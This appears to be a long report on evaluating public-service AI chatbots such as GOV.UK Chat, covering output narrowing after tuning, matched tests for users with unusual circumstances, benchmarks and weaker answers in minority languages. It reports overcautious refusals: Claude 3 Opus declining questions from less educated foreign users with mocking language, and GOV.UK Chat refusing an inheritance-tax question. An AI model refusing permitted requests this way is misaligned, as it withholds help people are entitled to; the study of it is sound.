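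*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the narrowness is already present in the base model. Answers from four Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later stages made them only modestly more similar. The researchers then ran their own SFT on a small Llama base model, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still came to favour a particular metaphor for four of the five topics, so it must have got these from its earlier training.

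They also tried to introduce new preferences. With a single training example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still preferred to call time a river, doing so in 48% of its answers. A single example of an already common comparison, by contrast, made that comparison much more common. But five to seven copies of an implausible example about time were enough to teach it to the model, so Fortier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one.

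The experiment still exposes a weakness in comparisons between base and tuned models. A base model may look varied partly because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request to answer. Fortier and colleagues made base models converge on favourite answers by changing only the prompt. A tester should therefore give the base model a few example questions with answers before measuring its variety. The examples should not suggest the answer under test.

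### Steering a model towards another outlook

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether tuning affects a model's steerability as well as its default answers. The paper uses "default collapse" to mean that a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one outlook, and "steerability loss" to mean that the model becomes less able to adopt another outlook on request. A model with a collapsed default can still follow such requests perfectly.

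Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension. One of the six dimensions runs from collectivism to individualism, and an invented example for it is whether to stay near relatives who need help or take a job abroad. For each dimension, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each end. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma-4 with SFT. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, out of training.

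At intervals during training, they asked the unseen questions in three ways:

- A neutral version measured the default answer.
- A steering version told the model to decide by a stated principle, such as putting individual autonomy first.
- A recognition version asked only which option fitted that principle.

A model passed the steering or recognition test on a question only if it chose correctly for both ends of the dimension.

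Under SFT, default collapse came within a small part of the first pass through the training data, with the models choosing the option they had been trained towards on nearly all unseen questions. Steerability started high and fell as training continued, including on the questions about work and family. The final Llama-3.1 models could hardly be steered. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model led to a greater loss of steerability.

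Recognition declined at about the same rate, and the model failed the recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller group of questions, it picked the right option in the recognition test but did not follow the instruction to choose it. Dierking and colleagues call the first kind "can't" failures and the second "won't" failures, and conclude that "can't" failures account for most of the loss.

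That conclusion needs some caution because the steering and recognition prompts were almost identical and offered the same two options. A model that had learned to pick the individualist option every time would fail both tests, even if it retained the concept of collectivism. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still write an argument for it, although this ability also declined with further training. A short round of extra training on recognition questions brought both scores back above 90%, so the models probably retained at least some knowledge that the multiple-choice tests did not detect.

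The training was deliberately one-sided. In most runs, every label favoured the same end of one dimension, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims and usually includes practice in following instructions. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models. Their results show that strong pressure in one direction can damage steerability, but do not show how often this happens in the assistants that governments buy.

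*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) provides some evidence from released models. It reports that current instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt to information in the prompt, while base models do this very well. In all ten comparisons, the tuned Gemma and Qwen models also assigned less accurate probabilities to their answers than the base versions did.

### Describing a range of answers but not producing it

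A model can accurately describe how answers vary and still give the same one every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Reversing the percentages switched its choice to B but did not produce a mixture.

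To get the mixture of answers right over separate calls, the model would have to choose at random, which it does badly. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

They measured the error by adding up the differences between the target percentages and the actual ones, then halving the total. Always choosing A when the target is 70/30 gives an error of 0.30. In three families of smaller models, they compared base and tuned versions on five targets:

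| Model family | Average error, base | Average error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable either, but tuning made every model family worse. Mistral's published description lists SFT but not RLHF, which is further evidence that preference tuning is not the only cause. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

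Two further tests make it more likely that instruction tuning is responsible. Extra training on text without instructions left a Qwen model's error at 0.17, slightly below its base version's. The researchers also took the difference between a base model's weights and those of the released tuned model, then added it to the base in steps. The error rose as they added more, and kept rising when they added 25% more than the full difference.

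Jang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the results of 100 opinion-survey questions. When they had GPT-4o play 100 people with different backgrounds and added up the answers, the average error was 0.46. When they asked it once per question for the whole distribution of answers, the error fell to 0.22.

Tuning did not remove the information, which is the useful result for a benefits service. A model that always gives the ordinary childcare rule might still list Carer's Allowance if asked about exceptions, although these experiments did not include that kind of question.

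### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agency may not get much more variety on open-ended requests by buying another model. The researchers gave 100 requests based on real users' chats to more than 70 models and report results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models' answers, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

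Those figures look high beside the 0.1 to 0.2 they found for answers to unrelated requests. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Among the original models' answers, they found pairs that offered different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range for answers from different models.

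Accounting for the objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and the original pairs scored that high about two to three times as often. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

Neither team compared the models with people. About 90% of the original answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have made this comparison since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models give a narrower range of answers than the writers they might replace.

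The results here also depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means that different models' answers are as alike as repeated answers from one model. The score was 0.91 using embeddings but 0.34 on one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, newer models became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed significantly, but models also became more different from one another on most of them. The evidence that all models are becoming alike is therefore weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

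Jiang and colleagues leave open whether tuning, the original training text or something else causes the similarity, but they found that reward models may contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer, and the reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when people rated the answers as about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning can amplify a difference that most people do not see.

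### Fine-tuning can also add variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) challenges the idea that fine-tuning always narrows a model. It takes the probability that two independent answers from a model match and divides it by the same probability for a human target. If people split 70/30 between two answers, their probability is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that splits 90/10 has a probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 0.82/0.58, or 1.41, which means it is too narrow. A model that splits 50/50 has a ratio of 0.86, which means it is too varied.

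The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Three began too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. They then fine-tuned all four on real people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that began close to it reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

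On programming tasks, two models wrote more varied solutions than people did and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety.

These results count against the claim that language models are inherently narrow, but they do not show that preference tuning is harmless. Skobelev and colleagues used SFT on a broad sample of human answers, which trains the model to imitate their variety, whereas preference tuning rewards whichever answer raters like best. The ratio also measures only the amount of variety. A model that splits 30/70 where people split 70/30 gets a perfect score of 1, so a tester also has to check which answers the model gives most often, as the researchers did separately.

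### What a narrowing score means for atypical cases

Suppose a developer makes two assistants from the same base model. One always tells couples with one earner that both partners must work, and the other always asks whether either partner receives Carer's Allowance. The first misinforms every carer, while the second can give every couple the right answer once they reply. Both get the lowest possible diversity score because each gives only one reply to the question, so a narrowing score does not show which assistant misinforms carers.

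Karouzos and colleagues give a similar warning about opinions. Their measures can detect that a model's range of answers has shrunk, but not which perspectives it has lost. A model could lose a minority's view and still score well by expressing the majority's view in many ways.

The steering test comes closer to what an atypical person needs, but it is easier in one important way, because Dierking and colleagues stated the principle the model should apply. A carer might write only that her husband gets Carer's Allowance, and the model has to work out that this changes the rule. It could pass the steering test and still miss that. It could also argue badly for collectivism but handle Carer's Allowance correctly, especially if the software has fetched the right page of guidance.

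Developers can learn more from the test than agencies can, because they have every checkpoint. If the base model mentions Carer's Allowance in a fifth of its answers and the mention disappears after SFT, the developer knows to look at the example answers before changing the preference data. An agency can still ask the finished service the same question 50 times. If the substance never changes, checking one answer covers almost everyone who asks in those words, but a mistake in that answer will also reach almost all of them.

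Lost variety matters more when a question is open, as when the council officer asks what objections residents might raise to a plan. A tester can find the objections the model leaves out by comparing its answers with objections residents have actually made.

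## Testing the service on people with unusual circumstances

Suppose 100 people ask a benefits chatbot the same question. Ninety need answer A, but ten need answer B because of a fact they don't mention, like the carers in the childcare example. If the chatbot gives A with probability q and never asks for the missing fact, its expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8q overall and 1 − q for the minority. Always giving A therefore scores 90% overall and 0% for the minority, while giving A 90% of the time scores 82% and 10%. A developer who picks the version with the best overall accuracy will pick the one that gives everyone in the minority the wrong answer.

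Average accuracy can even favour that version over one that asks a follow-up question. Suppose 15% of people in each group close the app instead of answering the question. The assistant that asks is then right for 85% of people, both overall and in the minority. Its average accuracy is lower, at 85% compared with 90%, although it serves the minority far better. An automated test that grades only the first reply might give it a score of zero.

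### Writing matched questions

A tester therefore needs a separate score for the minority, and can get one by asking the service questions that differ in a single fact. The tester first lists the facts that change answers. Caseworkers and helpline staff know many of them, often from people who came to them after getting a wrong answer elsewhere. The tester can find more in the guidance, where "unless" or "except" usually marks a group with a different answer. Using both sources helps because staff may never meet people who wrongly believe they cannot apply.

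The next job is to write the questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) provides a good starting point. LITRG, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, asked GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their heating payment. The reply opened with a plain no. That is right for a pensioner with no other income, but the charge depends on total taxable income and applies above £35,000. A matched set built on this question might look like this:

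| What the person writes | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give back my heating payment? | It depends on your total income. Do you have any other income? |
| The same, plus "I have no other income" | No |
| The same, plus "I also get £4,000 a year in taxable rent" | Yes |
| The same, plus "I have no other income and I left school at 15" | No |

The answer should change when someone mentions rental income but not when they mention school. The tester should give credit only if the service answers correctly for both the pensioner with no other income and the pensioner with rental income. An assistant that always says no then scores zero, no matter how few of the people who ask are landlords. One that says no at random 90% of the time scores 9% on average.

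Testers also need to word the unusual fact in several ways. A woman might write that her husband "gets money for looking after his mum" and never mention Carer's Allowance, so a test that always uses the official name is easier than the service's real task.

Testers can easily overlook where a person lives. Living in Scotland is not unusual, for example, but it puts a person in the minority on a UK-wide service. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In an example from the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, the model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

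Someone who knows the rules should write down the correct answers before anyone sees the service's replies. They should work from the regulations as well as GOV.UK, because an answer key based only on the website will have any gaps the website has.

### Scoring different failures separately

A single accuracy figure mixes together failures with very different consequences. Testers should count at least four kinds separately, and outside tests have found examples of each:

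- **Wrong answers.** LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. It said no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.
- **Omissions.** The consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rent. The reply correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance but left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with high costs could pay too much tax as a result.
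- **Refusals.** Which? also asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. GOV.UK Chat would not answer, even after the writer rephrased the question.
- **Failures to ask.** In another of the Open Data Institute's examples, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment deadline. It never asked for the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when.

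If a tester combines wrong answers and refusals into one score, a developer could improve it by replacing refusals with confident guesses. A refusal may send someone to a helpline, but wrongly telling them they are ineligible may stop them from claiming at all. Which? notes that people who follow a wrong answer about tax are still responsible for the tax they owe and may face a penalty.

Some replies are hard to classify. The answer about the heating payment opened with "no" but then suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold. Someone who reads the whole reply could work out the right answer, but LITRG fears that people will stop at the first line. The tester can therefore score the opening sentence separately from the whole reply.

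The service may also refuse to answer people with unusual circumstances more often. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router, a step in which the model sorts incoming questions and picks out requests for advice, which the tool does not fulfil. The more someone explains about their own life, the more their question may look like a request for advice. If the service answers an ordinary question but refuses the same question with the extra fact added, the router is probably the cause.

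Testers should count unnecessary follow-up questions too. Otherwise a service could avoid every failure to ask by putting ten questions to everyone.

### Why a random sample is not enough

Many evaluations grade the replies to a random sample of users' questions. A group that makes up 2% of traffic will contribute about ten questions to a sample of 500. If the service answers six of those ten correctly, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracy reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 31% to 83% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The service could therefore be failing most of these people or serving them nearly as well as everyone else.

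If a group asks about 2% of the questions, a random sample would need about 10,000 questions to include 200 from that group. For a circumstance that affects one person in a thousand, a random sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of including nobody affected by it.

Writing questions for the group directly takes much less work. If the service gets 120 of 200 such questions right, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. With 24 right answers out of 40, it is about 45% to 74%. That is precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank one rare circumstance against another. Testing 30 circumstances with 40 questions each would take 1,200 questions.

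Comparing groups takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% for one group to 80% for another, a tester needs about 200 questions for each group. Matched questions usually reduce that number, because the two versions of a question tend to be similarly difficult.

The 200 questions should all be different, though the tester can repeat some of them to check for consistency. Repeating one question 200 times measures how consistently the service answers that question, but gives little evidence of how it answers carers who phrase it differently or face another rule.

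The tester can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of traffic. If the service is right for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of traffic and for 92% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is about 91.4%, and the report should give all three figures. Random samples remain useful because they show how people phrase their questions and which facts they leave out.

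### What GOV.UK Chat's pilots measured

The Government Digital Service reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the first pilot, on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The team reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%.

Subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that dealt with only part of a question could count as inaccurate. This strict standard makes the 90% accuracy figure more impressive, but the figure does not distinguish omissions from false statements.

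The published results give accuracy across all topics but not by type of user. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. A group making up 2% of users would have supplied about 22 of the pairs and 27 of the app questions, so even a breakdown by type of user would have been imprecise for rare circumstances. The six criteria the team used to judge improvements include accuracy, completeness and reliability, but no comparison between groups.

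The team may know more than it has published. An official record from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, describes private test sets that pair users' questions with ideal answers. Testers also tried unusual inputs to find weaknesses and safety risks. It is unclear from the record whether either kind of test covered people such as carers.

The service answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different samples, but it shows why refusals should be scored separately.

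After the web pilot, the team enabled the tool to ask clarifying questions when a user's question was ambiguous. Months later, LITRG asked it about the heating payment. The question was clear but left out a fact that could change the answer, and the tool answered without first asking about other income. A service that asks for clarification only when the wording is ambiguous will miss many atypical cases.

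User surveys cannot replace testing the service on people with unusual circumstances. In the app survey, 73% of respondents found the tool useful, but a carer who is wrongly told that she does not qualify may well be satisfied with a quick, clear answer.

### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) created a public set of 22,066 questions about British government services for the Open Data Institute and its partners. They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had an AI model write questions in the style of public forum posts, with expected answers based on the pages. Every question has an invented asker with an age group, education, income level and other traits.

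The researchers tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. The models answered without access to GOV.UK pages, so the scores do not measure the performance of GOV.UK Chat, which can access those pages.

To score a reply, software splits it into separate claims, and a second model checks each claim against the expected answer. The score combines the proportion of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports with the proportion of the expected answer's facts that the reply covers. A perfect reply scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

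Every model's median score was higher than its average, because most answers were good but some were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. ChatGPT's typical answer was better, but its worst answers pulled its average down further. (The two models answered different numbers of questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

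Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that answer quality varied particularly for specialised or less common queries. That may be true, but the paper doesn't report results separately for common and uncommon queries. Its "long tail" is the set of low scores, many of which could have come from ordinary questions. The paper also doesn't break down results by type of asker, even though the dataset records each asker's traits.

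A breakdown by those traits might not help much. The traits can be a poor fit for the question, as in one published example where someone under 18 asks for help to pay an employee's tax refund. Traits such as education and income band also often have no effect on the right answer, unlike receiving Carer's Allowance. The benchmark gives rare topics more weight than real traffic would, because the researchers generated nine questions from each page, however few people read it. But this doesn't cover people with unusual circumstances who ask about common topics, such as a carer asking about childcare.

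The scoring method also avoids the hardest part of answering people with unusual circumstances. Majithia and colleagues point out that a GOV.UK page may contain many conditions, and that a judge would have to work out which ones apply to the asker. They considered this too resource-intensive and prone to error, so they compared replies with short expected answers instead. This was reasonable for such a large benchmark, but it makes the scores less informative about how well models handle exceptions.

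The scores may be too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies made on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answers did. If an expected answer contains ten facts, the reply makes about 27 claims, and for it to score 0.87, those ten facts must support at least 77% of its claims, or about 21. Some claims were repetitions, but the small Llama model that judged them may also have been lenient. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from different stages of the process by hand and found only minor differences between human and model judgements of the claims.

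The benchmark's strongest result is that models almost never declined to answer, even where their answers were badly wrong. Without example answers to copy, they declined between 0% and 1.4% of the time. The refusal detector wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers, and only Kimi-K2's refusal rate was clearly above that error rate. But the benchmark has no category for a reply that asks for a missing fact. Such a reply would probably score close to zero or count as a refusal, so a model that learned to ask carers the right question could do worse on this test.

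### When an irrelevant detail changes the answer

People with unusual circumstances can also get worse answers because of details that should make no difference. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by placing short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 on common misconceptions. The biographies varied the person's education, command of English and country, none of which changes the right answer to a science question.

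In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that kept the hobbies and other details the same and changed only the level of education. The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
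| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by more than 25 points when the Iranian had less education, but by only 2.4 points when the American did. The combination of nationality and education therefore mattered much more than either trait alone. GPT-4's score barely changed in this comparison, although it fell by two to three points with another set of biographies of less educated people.

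Llama's scores fell with every biography, and fell further for the more educated American than for the less educated one. This needs a different explanation, which may simply be that extra text lowers this small model's scores. A tester should therefore compare scores between two biographies of similar length, as well as between each biography and none.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy may have come from refusals, because the researchers counted correct answers as a share of all questions, including those it refused. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them. Claude sometimes answered the same question for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain those refusals.

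These models are old, released in 2023 and 2024. The paper dates from June 2024, although the researchers presented it at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT's *Study*. By October 2025, GOV.UK Chat was running on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4. The results justify repeating the test on current services, but the 25-point drop is not an estimate of what users of those services experience.

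The biographies were also exaggerated, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. In one, Alexei describes his fishing and his small Russian village in broken English before the question begins. Few people would introduce themselves to a benefits chatbot like this. But America.gov encourages people to describe their circumstances, and they will include irrelevant details along with relevant ones. A more realistic test would add an ordinary detail or two to a benefits question and check that the answer stays the same.

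Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their own beliefs. They also suggest that bias in the training text may contribute, but they did not test either explanation.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A service can fail people with unusual needs even when it uses no preference tuning. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied a chatbot that Atlanta residents use to report local problems. One resident had to describe a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. The chatbot matched keywords against a fixed list and did not rely on raters' preferences.

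In a service such as GOV.UK Chat, an error can arise at several stages. The software first screens messages for personal data. The router then decides how to handle the question, a search finds relevant passages, and Claude writes an answer from them. A final check, or guardrail, can block that answer. To find the cause, a tester changes one part at a time, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the answer becomes correct:

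| What the tester changes | Likely cause if the answer becomes correct |
|---|---|
| Adds a missing exception to the guidance | Missing guidance |
| Gives the model the right passage directly | Poor retrieval |
| Skips the router or the final check | Routing or guardrails |
| Restates the person's unusual fact in official terms | A fact the model ignored or misunderstood |
| Replaces the operator's instructions to the model | The instructions |
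| Uses a copy of the model from just before preference tuning | Preference tuning |

Each version needs several runs, because a model may correct itself by chance.

Testers should check early whether the search retrieves the right passages. According to DSIT's record, the software divides about 100,000 GOV.UK pages into roughly 700,000 passages. A rule and its exception may end up in different passages, and the search may return only the rule. A separate Amazon model represents the meaning of each text for this search, so Claude's preference tuning cannot be why the search misses a passage.

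Suppose a service gives wrong answers to 40 of 100 carers' questions. In eight cases, the guidance doesn't mention the exception that applies. In another 20, the answer becomes correct once the tester supplies the right passage. In the remaining 12, the model had the rule and still got the answer wrong. Restating the relevant fact about the carer more clearly might correct five of these, which would suggest that the model hadn't connected the carer's own words with the rule. Preference tuning could have contributed to any of the 12, but it probably had little to do with the other 28. Causes can also overlap. A model might need both the right passage and a clearer statement of the fact, so that neither change alone would correct the answer. The tester should therefore try combinations of changes on the cases that remain.

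Finding the cause matters because the Government Digital Service wants every improvement to work across the whole site and rules out special fixes for individual questions. A better way of dividing pages could help people covered by many different exceptions. New instructions to the model would not help a carer if the text about their exception never reached the model.

An agency can make most of these changes if it has access to the service's software, but it usually cannot undo the preference tuning. According to DSIT's record, the GOV.UK team does not train the Claude model it uses. Switching to another company's model would not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the two models would also differ in training text, size and much else.

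Researchers can run the comparison on an open model such as Olmo 3, giving the same passages and matched questions to the versions from just before and just after preference tuning. If the earlier version applies the exception for carers and the later one does not, preference tuning is the likely cause.

A stronger experiment would tune two copies of the same open model on raters' preferences between answers to the same questions. Raters for the first copy would have to guess who was asking, while raters for the second would see a description of the person. If only the first copy neglected carers, the cause would be the raters' lack of information, and preference tuning could stay. The result would still apply only to that model, so an agency that uses Claude or Gemini would need the supplier to run the same test.

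## Testing the service in small languages and dialects

A chatbot can give a carer who asks about free childcare in Somali a worse answer than one who asks in English, even though the same rules apply to both. It may misread the question, fail to find the right guidance, get the rule wrong, or muddle a correct rule in its reply. People often attribute all of these failures to Somali being a low-resource language, a term that covers very different situations.

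### What "low-resource" means

Researchers apply the label "low-resource" loosely to languages with little digital text or few test questions. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found this label or a similar one applied to 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers. Some of these languages have a few hundred speakers and others have more than a billion.

Their index replaces the label with a score from 0 to 100. It covers 8,168 languages and combines six resources: large text collections, models that list the language as supported, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel texts, which give the same content in two languages. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10, and 3,609 score zero. Benchmarks are the scarcest resource. At least one grammar exists for 2,964 languages, but only 210 languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks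 the index counts. An agency that wants to check a model in a language that none of them covers will probably have to write its own test.

A language's number of speakers does not reliably predict its score. Basque and Welsh score well for their size because institutions and volunteers have built resources for them. Malay scores only 24, although the index lists it with about 250 million speakers. Its score is low because researchers file most of the relevant text under Indonesian, which ranks 11th, so a model may handle Malay much better than the score suggests.

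The score is also a poor substitute for testing the task itself. Across 112 languages, the amount of parallel text correlated with models' reading comprehension at 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.65 for all six resources combined. Massoud and Ahmadi count only whether a resource exists, so a language gets credit for appearing on a model's list even if the model writes it badly.

A language can have plenty of text overall but very little on one subject. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about specialised fields and tasks. It applies well to public services, because a Spanish speaker in Minnesota needs text about Minnesota's rules, and millions of Spanish pages about football are little help.

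### Why answers get worse

The most obvious cause is a lack of training text. According to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), Bengali has about 285 million speakers, or 3.6% of the world's population, but makes up less than 0.5% of web content. English makes up nearly half. Roy and Roy estimate that developers have about 67 tokens of English training text for every token of Bengali. The ratio is only a rough guide because it compares two separate collections, one of 2 trillion English tokens and one of 30 billion Bengali tokens.

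The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compares how many people speak each of many languages with how many web pages use it, and finds the same imbalance. It concludes that models often lack accuracy where they could matter most. That is plausible, and the comparison supports the explanation, but it contains no accuracy figures and so doesn't show how large the effect is.

Bengali text also breaks into more tokens than English, because the software that splits text into tokens usually works best on languages written in the Latin alphabet and tends to cut Bengali words into fragments. In Roy and Roy's illustration, the phrase "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. At that rate, a Bengali reply limited to 500 tokens would hold only as much content as about 190 tokens of English. If a service cuts off long replies, a Bengali speaker could lose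 the last paragraph, which is often where the exceptions are.

The next possible cause is post-training, which *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes as still predominantly English-centric. A reward model trained on few comparisons of Somali answers has to score them using what it learned from English ones, so it might give a high score to a confident Somali answer that a Somali-speaking rater would reject. Such mistakes could matter a lot because preference tuning amplifies small differences in reward. However, there is much less evidence for this cause than for the lack of text.

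Some services try to avoid these problems by translating the question into English and the reply back. Suppose each translation preserves the important facts 95% of the time and the English service answers correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole process gives a correct answer about 81% of the time.

Official terms are especially easy to mistranslate. In *AI for eGovernance* (2026), Amol and Wanzare interviewed 17 users and support staff of Kenya's online government services and found that official English terms often had no standard Swahili equivalent. They also cite research from South Africa, where speakers of indigenous languages encountered mistranslated policy terms. A translator that uses two different words for "exemption" in one reply can make a reader think there are two schemes.

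A service that searches official guidance can also fail at the search step. If the guidance is in English, the search has to match a Somali question to an English passage, and it may miss the passage even when the model could have written a good Somali answer from it.

### Eight models in Kazakh and Mongolian

Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. People translated the questions, which covered facts, reasoning, technical subjects and Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Each model also answered the Kazakh and Mongolian questions by translating them into English, answering in English and translating the answers back. Each of the 2,000 responses got up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

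This table gives the scores for direct answers as a percentage of the maximum:

| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

The average gap was 13.8 points for Kazakh and 16.7 for Mongolian, but more than half of each came from one model, Aya Expanse. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Its developer built it to cover many languages, including relatives of Kazakh, yet it often replied in Kyrgyz to questions in Kazakh. The five models trained mainly on English lost only four or five points. An agency that chose a model by the number of languages listed for it could easily have picked Aya Expanse, the worst of the eight.

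Beibitkhan warns of a "fluency illusion", in which answers read well but contain errors. The published figures imply that seven of the eight models scored about 98% or more for fluency in Mongolian but only 70% to 72% for accuracy, so a Mongolian speaker could not have spotted the errors from the quality of the writing. The averages seem to give the warning weaker support, since accuracy in Kazakh fell by 13 points and fluency by 11, but the fluency average was pulled down by the eighth model, Aya Expanse, whose replies in the wrong language scored zero. Language explains only part of the shortfall in accuracy, because the eight models averaged 78.5% even in English.

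Working through English first made little difference overall. It raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian, and lowered those of the English-trained models by about 1 point. Replies became roughly 40% shorter but, on average, no less complete. The gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek could be partly chance, because they rest on 100 answers per language and method, with one attempt at each question. Another AI model also helped grade the answers. Even so, the test shows that an agency should try translation with its own model before assuming it will help.

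### Election questions in Spanish

A gap can appear even in a language with abundant text. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbot models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions, and five contained disputed claims about elections. The models could search the web.

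On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%.

About 64% of the drop came from answers that were correct but incomplete or unclear. They left out deadlines, accepted forms of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which some voters can cast when they lack the right documents. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Literal translation sometimes blurred the difference between polling places and county election offices. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

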